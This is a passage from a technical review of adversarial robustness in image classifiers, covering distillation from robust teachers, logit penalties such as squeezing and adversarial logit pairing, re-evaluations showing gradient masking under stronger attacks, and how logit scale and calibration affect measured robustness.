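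The shuffled targets with corrected errors lead to the same conclusion. With the lower classes in random order, correcting the teacher's errors alone reduced robust accuracy to 0.1%. The hybrid targets also remove most of these errors, because a standard network classifies nearly all training images correctly. The hybrid therefore doesn't show how much the adversarially trained teacher's ranking matters on images the teacher classifies correctly. Testing that would require correcting only the teacher's errors and leaving the rest of its ranking unchanged.

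A defender of small gaps can still object that training students on small-gap targets doesn't guarantee small gaps in their outputs. Seguin and colleagues matched the logits only on unmodified training images, and they don't report the hybrid students' gaps on test images. If those gaps were large, the students lacked the property that was supposed to make them robust. The experiment also can't rule out that small gaps are necessary for robustness, because it only tests whether they are sufficient.

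The by-product view is compatible with the hybrid. Fixing the logits at separate points doesn't determine how fast they change around those points. A hybrid student could have the same logit gap on an image as the adversarially trained teacher but much steeper slopes, so an attacker could close the gap with a perturbation of at most 8/255.

Seguin and colleagues also examined the students' inner layers, and the results support this reading. For each image, they collected many attacked copies within 8/255 and examined the cloud of points these formed in each layer. A large cloud means that small changes to the image have large effects in that layer. In a standard network, the clouds grew quickly in the early layers and became hard to separate from those of other images. Nearly the same thing happened in the hybrid students and those with corrected errors, starting in the first block of layers.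 In students with some robustness, the clouds stayed easier to separate in the deeper layers. The choice of classes in the targets therefore affected the sensitivity of the whole network, even though the sizes of the target logits were the same.

This reduces the conflict between the two views. Low sensitivity can make a model resist the attack, while the class rankings and mistakes make a student less sensitive when it is trained only on unmodified images.

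### Robust teachers that can't pass on their robustness

How long the teacher was trained also matters. Students of a teacher from epoch 20 reached nearly 40% robust accuracy, but students of the same teacher at epoch 200 had none. The teacher was still robust at epoch 200, but its logit gaps on the training images, the only images used to train the students, had grown by then, as described earlier.

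Seguin and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger gaps in the targets. But a network this late in training has probably also stopped making most of its mistakes on unmodified training images, so its targets would resemble the corrected ones. Correcting the targets removed the robustness even when the gaps were small, so larger gaps aren't needed to explain the failure. The lack of mistakes could also explain the result for Goldblum and colleagues' adversarially trained wide ResNet, whose student was so accurate on unmodified images.

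The late teachers also show that this view has a limit. Seguin and colleagues write that the information needed for robust representations is "entirely contained" in an adversarially trained network's outputs. That can't be true of the outputs on training images in general, because the teacher at epoch 200 is robust and its students aren't. The finely tuned logits help a student learn robustness from unmodified images, but a network can be robust without producing them on its training images.

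*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and adds a term that aligns the student's input gradients with the teacher's. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student can then be at least as robust as the teacher. Matching gradients addresses a gap in logit targets, which specify values only at the training images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) instead matches the teacher's internal features to improve the trade-off between accuracy and guaranteed robustness.

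### Newer work on robust distillation

Most recent work uses adversarial distillation, in which the student trains on attacked images and a robust teacher supplies the targets. Goldblum and colleagues introduced a version of it in the same paper, and it raised the robust accuracy of their MobileNetV2 student from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's. Because training on attacked images also makes the student robust, these experiments can't isolate the effect of the targets, but they can test whether the teacher's responses to particular images still matter.

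In *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, Park and Min (2024) tried almost the same correction as Seguin and colleagues. They swapped the probabilities of the predicted and correct classes whenever the teacher mislabelled an attacked image. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.06% to 50.13%. In another variant, the student trained on unmodified versions of the images that the teacher got wrong. Correcting the teacher's errors on those images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.82% to 50.26%, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs. So the teacher's mistakes are not essential to robustness in general. They seem to matter so much in Seguin and colleagues' experiments because the students there did not train on attacked images.

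More robust teachers don't reliably produce more robust students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compared four teachers from RobustBench using the same ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how far the student's accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from its best epoch to its final one.

| Teacher (RobustBench name) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's late fall |
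|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024Adversarial | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points |
| Rebuffi2021Fixing | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points |
| Gowal2021Improving | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points |
| Chen2021LTD | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points |

The least robust teacher had the most robust student. The two teachers whose students performed poorly were very confident on images altered to attack the student, and the other two were less certain. When Lee and Chung mixed growing proportions of the true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs, the student's predictions under attack depended increasingly on the particular training data. This agrees with what happened to Goldblum and colleagues' students when the true labels were added to the loss, although the effect was far less drastic.

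They also weighted each image according to how uncertain the teacher was about the version altered to fool the student. With the Bartoldson teacher, adding these weights to the same distillation method raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.9% to 50.3%, so treating images differently evidently helps.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, identified the images that cause the trouble. For each network design, the researchers trained 60 networks, ten with each of six methods, and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong at their best epoch. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, but only 1,559 for a large wide ResNet. They call these images robustly unlearnable, but the difference between the two counts means that the images are too hard for a particular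 design, not necessarily mislabelled or meaningless.

A calculation with two classes explains why the teacher's confidence matters on these images. Let $f$ be the student's logit for the correct class minus that for the other, and let $p$ be the probability that the teacher gives the correct class. The slope of the student's cross-entropy loss with respect to $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}} - p.$$

A student that can't recognise the image starts near $f = 0$, where the slope of the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} - p$. If the teacher's probability $p$ is also ½, the slope is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If $p$ is 0 or 1, the slope is as steep as it would be with the true label. The student then has to reduce the loss in some other way, such as memorising accidental details of that image.

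Lee and Chung prove that this can destroy robustness in a simplified two-layer network built so that it can't detect the useful feature in the hard images. The error under attack on new, learnable images goes to zero with an undecided teacher, but is at least about one half, no better than guessing, with a confident one. Because the proof assumes the mismatch between teacher and student, it shows that the mechanism is possible, and evidence from real networks is needed to show that it occurs there.

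One experiment used CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, ordinary adversarial training and distillation from the confident Gowal teacher got worse, while distillation from the less certain Chen teacher remained stable. Another experiment tested five distillation methods with two teachers that differed greatly in their uncertainty on the hard images. Uncertainty was measured by entropy, which is zero for complete certainty and 2.30 when all ten classes are equally likely.

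| Teacher's entropy on the hard images | Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | Student's late fall in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 1.88 | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

These are averages over the five methods. The teachers were different networks, so something other than their entropy on the hard images could have caused the ten-point difference. The experiment with replaced images is more convincing because it changes the training set but keeps the same teacher.

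Lee and Chung also distilled an adversarially trained network into a new copy of itself. Using the teacher from its best epoch reduced the student's drop in robust accuracy late in training, while using the teacher from its last epoch made the drop worse. Seguin and colleagues had seen a more extreme version of this pattern, in which students lost all their robustness.

The newer results support the claim that image-specific confidence matters, which was the weaker half of Seguin and colleagues' case, but they offer much less support for the claim about class rankings. Entropy predicts which teachers work well in adversarial distillation, yet it stays the same when the probabilities move to different classes, so it can't distinguish the original targets from the hybrid ones. The theoretical model has only two classes, so it has no ranking of wrong answers. The detailed rankings may matter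 mainly when a student has to learn robustness from unmodified images. No later study seems to have repeated Seguin and colleagues' manipulations, so that evidence still comes from one ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10.

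## Whether forcing logits to be small makes a classifier robust

If small logits or small gaps protect a classifier, discouraging large logits during training should make it robust, even without adversarial examples. Researchers tried this in 2018 and 2019, and their networks seemed to resist attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared when others attacked similar networks more thoroughly. Adding logit penalties to adversarial training has worked somewhat better, but the gains are small and unreliable.

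### Four ways to keep logits small

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the training loss. In the version that Shafahi and colleagues used, the loss for a batch of images is

$$L + \beta\,\|Z\|_F,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy, $\|Z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits in the batch, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

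Label smoothing changes the labels instead. With $N$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the correct class gets a target probability of $1-\alpha+\alpha/N$ and every other class gets $\alpha/N$. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the softmax probabilities equal these targets, which happens at a logit gap of

$$\ln\Big(1 + \frac{N(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

With ten classes, the logit gap that minimizes the label-smoothed loss is 3.7 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Without smoothing, widening the gap on a correctly classified image always lowers the cross-entropy.

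Clean logit pairing picks random pairs of unmodified images and penalises the squared difference between their logits:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|z(x_i) - z(x_{i+m/2})\big\|^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of images in the batch. It seems odd to push a network towards the same logits for a cat and a truck. But the average squared difference between random pairs is twice the variance, so the term simply penalises logits that vary a lot from image to image. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control experiment and were surprised that it seemed to give high robustness. They suspected that the network was learning smaller logits, which led them to try squeezing.

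Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares each image $x_i$ with its own attacked copy $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|^2.$$

A network can reduce this penalty by responding less to the attack, which is the purpose of the method. It can also shrink its logits, as Summers and Dinneen (2019) point out in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*. Suppose an attack changes two logits from 5 and 3 to 3 and 4, for a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5. If the network halves all its logits, the penalty falls to 1.25, but the attack still changes the prediction.

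### The original claims

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised accuracy under attack from 1.5%, the figure for the best earlier defence, to 27.9%, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Their own adversarially trained network, a fairer baseline, reached 3.9%, so accuracy with ALP was still about seven times higher. The attacker had to cause one particular wrong prediction, which is harder than causing any error, and could take no more than ten steps. On smaller datasets the gains over adversarial training were modest, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

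Shafahi and colleagues went further and trained without adversarial examples. They combined logit squeezing or label smoothing with Gaussian noise, small random changes to every pixel of the training images. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results under twenty-step PGD attacks at 8/255, which either increase the cross-entropy or reduce the correct class's lead over the others. Noise levels are standard deviations on the 0–255 scale.

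| Training | Unmodified images | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| Squeezing, noise 30 | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Label smoothing 0.95, noise 30 | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Label smoothing 0.95, noise 40 | 86.1% | 46.8% | 19.3% |

Under the logit-difference attack, logit squeezing was about 50% accurate and adversarial training about 47%. Squeezing was also more accurate on unmodified images. But the results for the label-smoothed networks had already given reason to doubt these figures. The choice of attack changed accuracy by more than 27 points for the last network in the table, compared with one point for the adversarially trained network. If one attack misses that many adversarial examples, the other may be missing some too.

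On MNIST, they also tested each ingredient separately. The attack was forty-step PGD at 0.3, and the noise level is on the 0–1 scale.

| Training | Unmodified images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.5 only | 99.2% | 11.8% |
| Squeezing only | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing 0.2 only | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing 0.95 only | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing, noise 0.5 | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing 0.5, noise 0.5 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
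| Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.2% |

The failure of squeezing without noise is weak evidence, because that network hadn't learned to classify digits properly. The label-smoothed networks are a much better test. Training pushed one towards a gap of only 0.4, and it classified more than 99% of unmodified digits correctly but got every attacked digit wrong. If small gaps were enough to protect a classifier, this network should have been robust.

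Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the penalties need noise to work. They suggested that noise extends the penalty's effect to images slightly different from the training images, which are the images an attacker searches. This would explain why combining a penalty with noise did so much better than using either alone, if the attack was strong enough to measure robustness.

### Re-evaluations with stronger attacks

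Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the attacker made the network predict the intended wrong class on 98.6% of images, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%. Attacks on the ALP network needed more steps than attacks on a network with standard training, but accuracy fell to near zero on both.

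Kannan and colleagues accepted this result, but said that their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%, but it shows that an attack with ten or twenty steps is far too weak to support such a claim.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all the pairing and squeezing methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained the squeezing and clean-pairing networks themselves, with Gaussian noise, and attacked 1,000 test images per dataset. The MNIST results below use a limit of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale (0.3 on the 0–1 scale), with small steps of 2.55 and large steps of 50.

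| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, noise | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Squeezing, noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The stronger attack removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the two cheap methods but took only seven points off adversarial training.

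On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack reversed the ranking of logit squeezing and adversarial training. With perturbations limited to 16/255, squeezing had 27.0% accuracy under the default ten-step attack, and adversarial training had 16.0%. With 400 steps and 100 starts, squeezing fell to 1.7% and adversarial training to 6.7%. Clean logit pairing fell from 2.8% to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, squeezing and clean logit pairing both fell from over 12% to under 1%.

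Summers and Dinneen tested label smoothing without noise on CIFAR-10. In one of their networks, smoothing reduced the range of the logits from about 20 to 1.2. Their label-smoothed network had 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, but 34.4% with twenty steps and 7.2% with 1,000. On CIFAR-100, twenty steps reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

### Why restarts and step size matter

PGD works well when the loss rises fairly steadily from the original image towards an adversarial example. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that squeezing and pairing can create many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers the loss. Because PGD takes small steps, it can get stuck at one of them even if an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the perturbation limit.

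The penalties make attacks harder by changing the shape of the loss surface. Small gradients alone wouldn't have this effect, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Dividing all the gradients by ten would leave its steps unchanged.

A larger step can carry the attacker past a small local maximum. On MNIST, forty steps of 2.55 cover at most 102 units per pixel, so an attacker who spends many of them circling a local maximum has few left to explore further. A single step of 50 covers almost two thirds of the distance from a pixel's original value to the limit. The best step size differs between networks, so Mosbach and colleagues tried a grid of step sizes and step counts and chose one combination for their final attack.

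Restarts help because each one begins at a different random point, possibly on a slope that leads to an adversarial example, and one success is enough to count the image as vulnerable. Suppose only one start in 1,000 succeeds on a given image. A single run then fails 99.9% of the time and makes the image look safe, but the chance that 10,000 independent runs all fail is $0.999^{10000}$, less than one in 20,000.

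For individual MNIST images, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss from each of 10,000 starting points. On some images, the loss rose above 2.3 only from a good starting point. A loss above 2.3 guarantees an error because the correct class then has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability.

*Square Attack* (2019) introduced the gradient-free attack used in AutoAttack and tested it on Mosbach and colleagues' networks, providing a check that doesn't depend on gradients. The attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and uses the network's outputs to decide which changes to keep. In a single run of up to 20,000 queries, it reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.6% for squeezing and 6.1% for clean pairing. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 7.2% and 0.2%, respectively. The squeezed MNIST network was even less accurate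 under this attack than under PGD with 10,000 restarts, so it is clearly vulnerable.

### The missing AutoAttack results

No one seems to have published a full AutoAttack evaluation of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained with noise and squeezing. Their paper came out before AutoAttack existed. The closest substitute is the Square Attack test, which was run on similar networks from another group and covers only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

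Shafahi and colleagues ran stronger attacks on one squeezed CIFAR-10 network. Nine restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%. Increasing the steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered it from 49.7% to 40.9%, which they acknowledged was worse than adversarial training. They didn't report an attack that combined many steps with many restarts, or a search over step sizes. Together, these broke the networks that Mosbach and colleagues tested.

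They checked for gradient masking in two other ways. Attacks with unlimited perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, and the loss looked smooth around the eight images they plotted. Both checks are fairly weak, because unlimited attacks can succeed even when the gradients mislead an attacker within 8/255, and plotting the loss around eight images along two random directions could easily miss the bumps that matter.

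Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST networks would probably fail a stronger attack. One trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 and a noise level of 0.5 scored 72.4% under forty-step PGD. Mosbach and colleagues used the same weight and noise level and measured 70.6% under a similar attack, but only 5.0% under a stronger one. The CIFAR-10 networks are harder to judge because Shafahi and colleagues used a larger network and more noise than Mosbach and colleagues, and allowed the attacker half as much change per pixel. Part of the remaining 40.9% accuracy could therefore be real robustness.

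Researchers are still trying to make classifiers robust without adversarial training. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) combines a penalty on the variance of the logits with training on partly masked images. It reports 87.6% accuracy on unmodified images and, under Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss, accuracy close to the 42.3% of TRADES. But the method's accuracy was 62.7% under twenty-step PGD and only 36.9% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. These two attacks normally increase the same loss, so the 26-point gap suggests that ordinary PGD again missed many adversarial examples. Since AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, accuracy under the full suite should be at most about 36.9%.

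### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

A penalty that fails on its own could still help when combined with training on attacked images. Mosbach and colleagues compared adversarial training with and without ALP, using either attacked images only or an equal mix of attacked and unmodified images. The table shows accuracy under their strongest attack.

| Dataset | Half attacked | Half attacked, with ALP | All attacked | All attacked, with ALP |
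|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

ALP helped on all three datasets when half of the training images were unmodified, but not when all of them were attacked. In the second case, it also lowered accuracy on unmodified Tiny ImageNet images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure that even the gains were real, since ALP might also distort the loss surface.

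Summers and Dinneen investigated how much of ALP's benefit comes from smaller logits. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, ALP cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When they instead added only logit squeezing to adversarial training, they recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under ten-step PGD. Small logits therefore seem to account for some of the benefit, at least under that attack. Adding squeezing to ALP made the network worse.

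They then combined adversarial training with mild label smoothing, a squeezing penalty, a modified pairing term and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. The table includes results for SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly.

| Training | Unmodified images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
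| Adversarial | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial with ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

The combined method's lead over adversarial training was 5.7 points under twenty-step PGD but only 2.5 under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen infer that ALP and the combined method probably cause some gradient masking, which even 1,000 PGD steps failed to reveal, but that part of the gain is real. The 2.5-point lead is uncertain because it amounts to only 25 of the 1,000 images in the SPSA test. SPSA can also miss such masking. Under SPSA, the squeezed MNIST network of Mosbach and colleagues kept 54.1% accuracy, although its true accuracy under attack was at most 5.0%. The combined method also lowered accuracy on unmodified images by more than seven points.

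Yin and Ruan's *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (CVPR 2024) describes a later method, for which AutoAttack results are available. The method is based on the difference between the average logit gaps on correctly classified and misclassified training images. Adversarial training changes this difference, and Yin and Ruan found that it correlates with the loss on unmodified test images, positively early in training and negatively later. They therefore apply a penalty in the first epoch and reverse its sign for roughly the last ten epochs.

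The penalty is less direct than this motivation suggests. Yin and Ruan replace the logits with softmax probabilities and simplify the expression until the correct class drops out. The resulting penalty measures how unevenly the network spreads probability over the wrong classes. A second version adds a pairing term like ALP's, also computed on probabilities.

They tested both versions with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks trained with a million additional generated images. TRADES-S is a variant of TRADES.

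| Network | Base method | Base alone | With penalty | With penalty and pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 54.65% | 53.76% | 53.87% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES-S | 54.61% | 52.41% | 55.06% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 51.70% | 51.96% | 51.92% |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES | 59.44% | 58.12% | 58.74% |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES-S | 58.85% | 56.86% | 59.54% |
| Wide ResNet | MART | 57.08% | 57.44% | 58.07% |

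Robust accuracy rose in six of the twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 points, and fell in the other six, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Weaker attacks again made the penalty look more effective. For MART on ResNet-18, it raised accuracy by 3.6 points under forty-step PGD but by only 0.26 under AutoAttack. The method more reliably improved accuracy on unmodified images, which was its main purpose.

Researchers still use logit penalties. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a new penalty to adversarial training, while noting that critics have attributed the gains from earlier versions to gradient masking. Some newer methods penalise the network's response to an attack more than the size of its logits. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) penalises the largest distance an attack can move an image's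 logits, both in initial training and when the network later adapts to new kinds of attack. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) finds that adversarial logit pairing (ALP) improves robustness but clearly reduces accuracy, and replaces it with a term based on the relative size of the logits.

### Small logits as a cause of robustness

Shafahi and colleagues conjectured that shrinking the logits would also shrink the gradients, and it did when they added noise. On MNIST, squeezing with noise reduced the gradient gap but widened the logit gap, and stronger squeezing increased both effects. Label smoothing with noise reduced the gradient gap without widening the logit gap. Both combinations reached about 79% accuracy under the same attack. Even if that robustness had been real, small logit gaps couldn't explain it, because squeezing with noise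 made them larger.

Both combinations also switched off about 400 of the network's 1,024 final units, as adversarial training does. The squeezed network in this comparison had the same penalty weight and noise level as the one Mosbach and colleagues reduced to 5.0%. So a network can resemble an adversarially trained one in several respects and still have almost no robustness.

A likely reason for the failures is that a network can reduce the penalties without becoming harder to fool. Shrinking the last layer's weights reduces every logit without changing which images fool the network. Cross-entropy limits this because smaller logit gaps raise the loss on correctly classified images. But cross-entropy on unmodified images doesn't directly reward resisting an attack. In adversarial training, the loss is high whenever an attack succeeds, so the network has to become less sensitive to changes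 in the image relative to the size of its logit gaps.

These experiments show that small logits and small gaps are not enough to make a classifier robust. They don't rule out a minor benefit during adversarial training, where squeezing accounted for about half of ALP's small gain. But Kanai and colleagues' SOVR method widened the margins and improved adversarial training's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points, more than any gain in Yin and Ruan's table.

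## Whether logit scale and confidence can change without changing robustness

Multiplying all of a trained classifier's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its decisions or its robustness. It can still make the classifier look more robust than it is, because many attacks use the softmax probabilities and can fail when the logits are very large or very small. During training, however, the scale of the logits affects what the network learns.

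### Temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of a trained classifier by dividing all its logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T).$$

Developers usually choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on images held out from training. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

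Suppose a two-class network classifies 80% of images correctly and has a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 100 on every image. Its confidence is 98.2%, far above its accuracy. By the earlier two-class formula, cross-entropy is lowest at a gap of 1.39, so the best temperature is 4/1.39, or about 2.89. For the table, also suppose that the logits change linearly with the input, so that the input margin is exactly the logit gap divided by the gradient gap.

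| Temperature | Logit gap | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Gradient gap | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | nearly 100% | 8.00 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.82 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 2.89 | 1.39 | 80.0% | 0.50 | 34.7 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 51.0% | 0.68 | 1 | 0.04 |

The logit gap varies by a factor of 1,000, but the input margin stays the same. This is also true of networks with curved logits, since their decisions don't change. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that guarantees based on Lipschitz constants are unchanged too, because the temperature divides both the logit gap and the Lipschitz constant.

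The cross-entropy column shows why loss under attack can't substitute for robust accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy only if it adds the same fixed penalty for every error and otherwise depends only on the true label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition because it also depends on confidence. Le and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 networks where the one with higher accuracy under attack had the higher cross-entropy.

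### How large logits make attacks fail

PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y).$$

Each wrong class $k$ contributes its own direction to the attack's gradient, weighted by its probability $p_k$. If the logits are multiplied by 100, the gap of 2 in the earlier cat photograph becomes 200, and dog's probability falls to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which rounds anything much below $10^{-45}$ to zero, so the computed gradient is zero for every pixel. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works when gradients are small, but the sign of zero is zero and the image doesn't change.

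A smaller multiplier can also change the attack. In the original photograph, dog's weight is 7.4 times frog's. Tripling the logits raises that ratio to about 400, so the attack moves the image almost entirely toward dog, even if a smaller perturbation would reach frog. Dividing the logits by 100 gives all nine wrong classes nearly equal weight, and the attack may not find the nearest error then either.

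Defensive distillation is the best-known case. In work published in 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network, then trained a second network on its probabilities, both at a high temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 after training. Training at a high temperature produces larger logits because the softmax divides them by the temperature. At temperature 1, these logits are far too large for the softmax, and the gradients nearly vanish. The distilled networks seemed highly robust against the attacks of the time. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked them using differences between logits instead of softmax probabilities, and found adversarial examples for the distilled networks as well as for ordinary ones.

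Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect by changing only the temperature. They studied text classifiers, where attackers replace words or characters and watch how the predicted probabilities change. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives its accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words. In the last two columns, the attacker rescales the logits, finds adversarial examples for the rescaled network and tries them on the original. DDi is an adversarial training method.

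| Network | Mean confidence | Ordinary attack | Attack after calibration | Attack at the most damaging temperature found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1% | 20.42% | – | – |
| Standard, logits enlarged | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Standard, logits shrunk | 50.00% | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% | 22.16% |

Enlarging a network's logits almost tripled its measured robustness without changing its decisions, and calibration removed the whole gain. Shrinking the logits had a much weaker effect, but calibration didn't remove it. Raina and colleagues think this was because their optimiser had trouble finding the right temperature. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage solved the problem.

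The last row is more worrying because nobody enlarged those logits on purpose. One step of DDi normalises the gradients during training, which made the network extremely overconfident. Adding that step to standard training raised accuracy under attack to 53.03%, but calibration cut it to 21.36%. Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling the logits in every robustness evaluation.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

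AutoAttack handles the problem by running Auto-PGD on a second loss that doesn't depend on scale. As Le and colleagues write it, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the true-class margin, so the loss is negative while the prediction is right and positive once it is wrong. The cat photograph's three largest logits are 5, 3 and 1, which gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Tripling them gives −6/12, again −0.5. Adding a constant to all the logits has no effect either, because both parts of the fraction are differences.

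The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, it would equal the numerator on every correctly classified image. The loss on those images would then always be −1, and the attacker would have no gradient to follow.

This also means that the loss needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on a classifier like the film-review network. It also protects only against problems of scale. For example, the bumpy loss surfaces of networks trained with logit squeezing don't become smooth when an attacker switches to a ratio, so AutoAttack still needs Square Attack.

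### Confidence in 71 pairs of networks

The largest comparison of confidence is in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022). It covers 71 robust networks from RobustBench: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. It pairs each with a standard network of the same design, which had no adversarial training or extra training data. Several robust networks share a partner, so there are fewer than 71 standard networks.

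Confidence here is the largest softmax probability. Grabinski and colleagues averaged it separately over correct and incorrect predictions, for unmodified images and for images altered by PGD or Square Attack. The standard networks were very confident in both correct and incorrect predictions, and under PGD they were more confident in their errors than in their few correct predictions. The robust networks were generally less confident, especially when wrong, and Square Attack hardly changed their average confidence.

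The Square Attack results on the CIFAR datasets need some caution. Standard networks were at least as accurate under the attack as robust ones, although every standard network in the study has a listed robust accuracy of zero. Grabinski and colleagues infer that robust networks overfit to the attacks they were trained on. It seems at least as likely that the attack was weakly configured on CIFAR, since on ImageNet the standard network kept only 11.5% accuracy under Square Attack, while the robust ones kept 42% to 61%.

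They also tested whether confidence separates correct predictions from errors. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the errors have higher confidence. The table gives this measure for two network designs on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Unmodified | PGD | Square Attack |
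|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| Adversarial, usual pooling | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Adversarial, usual activation | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Adversarial, learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

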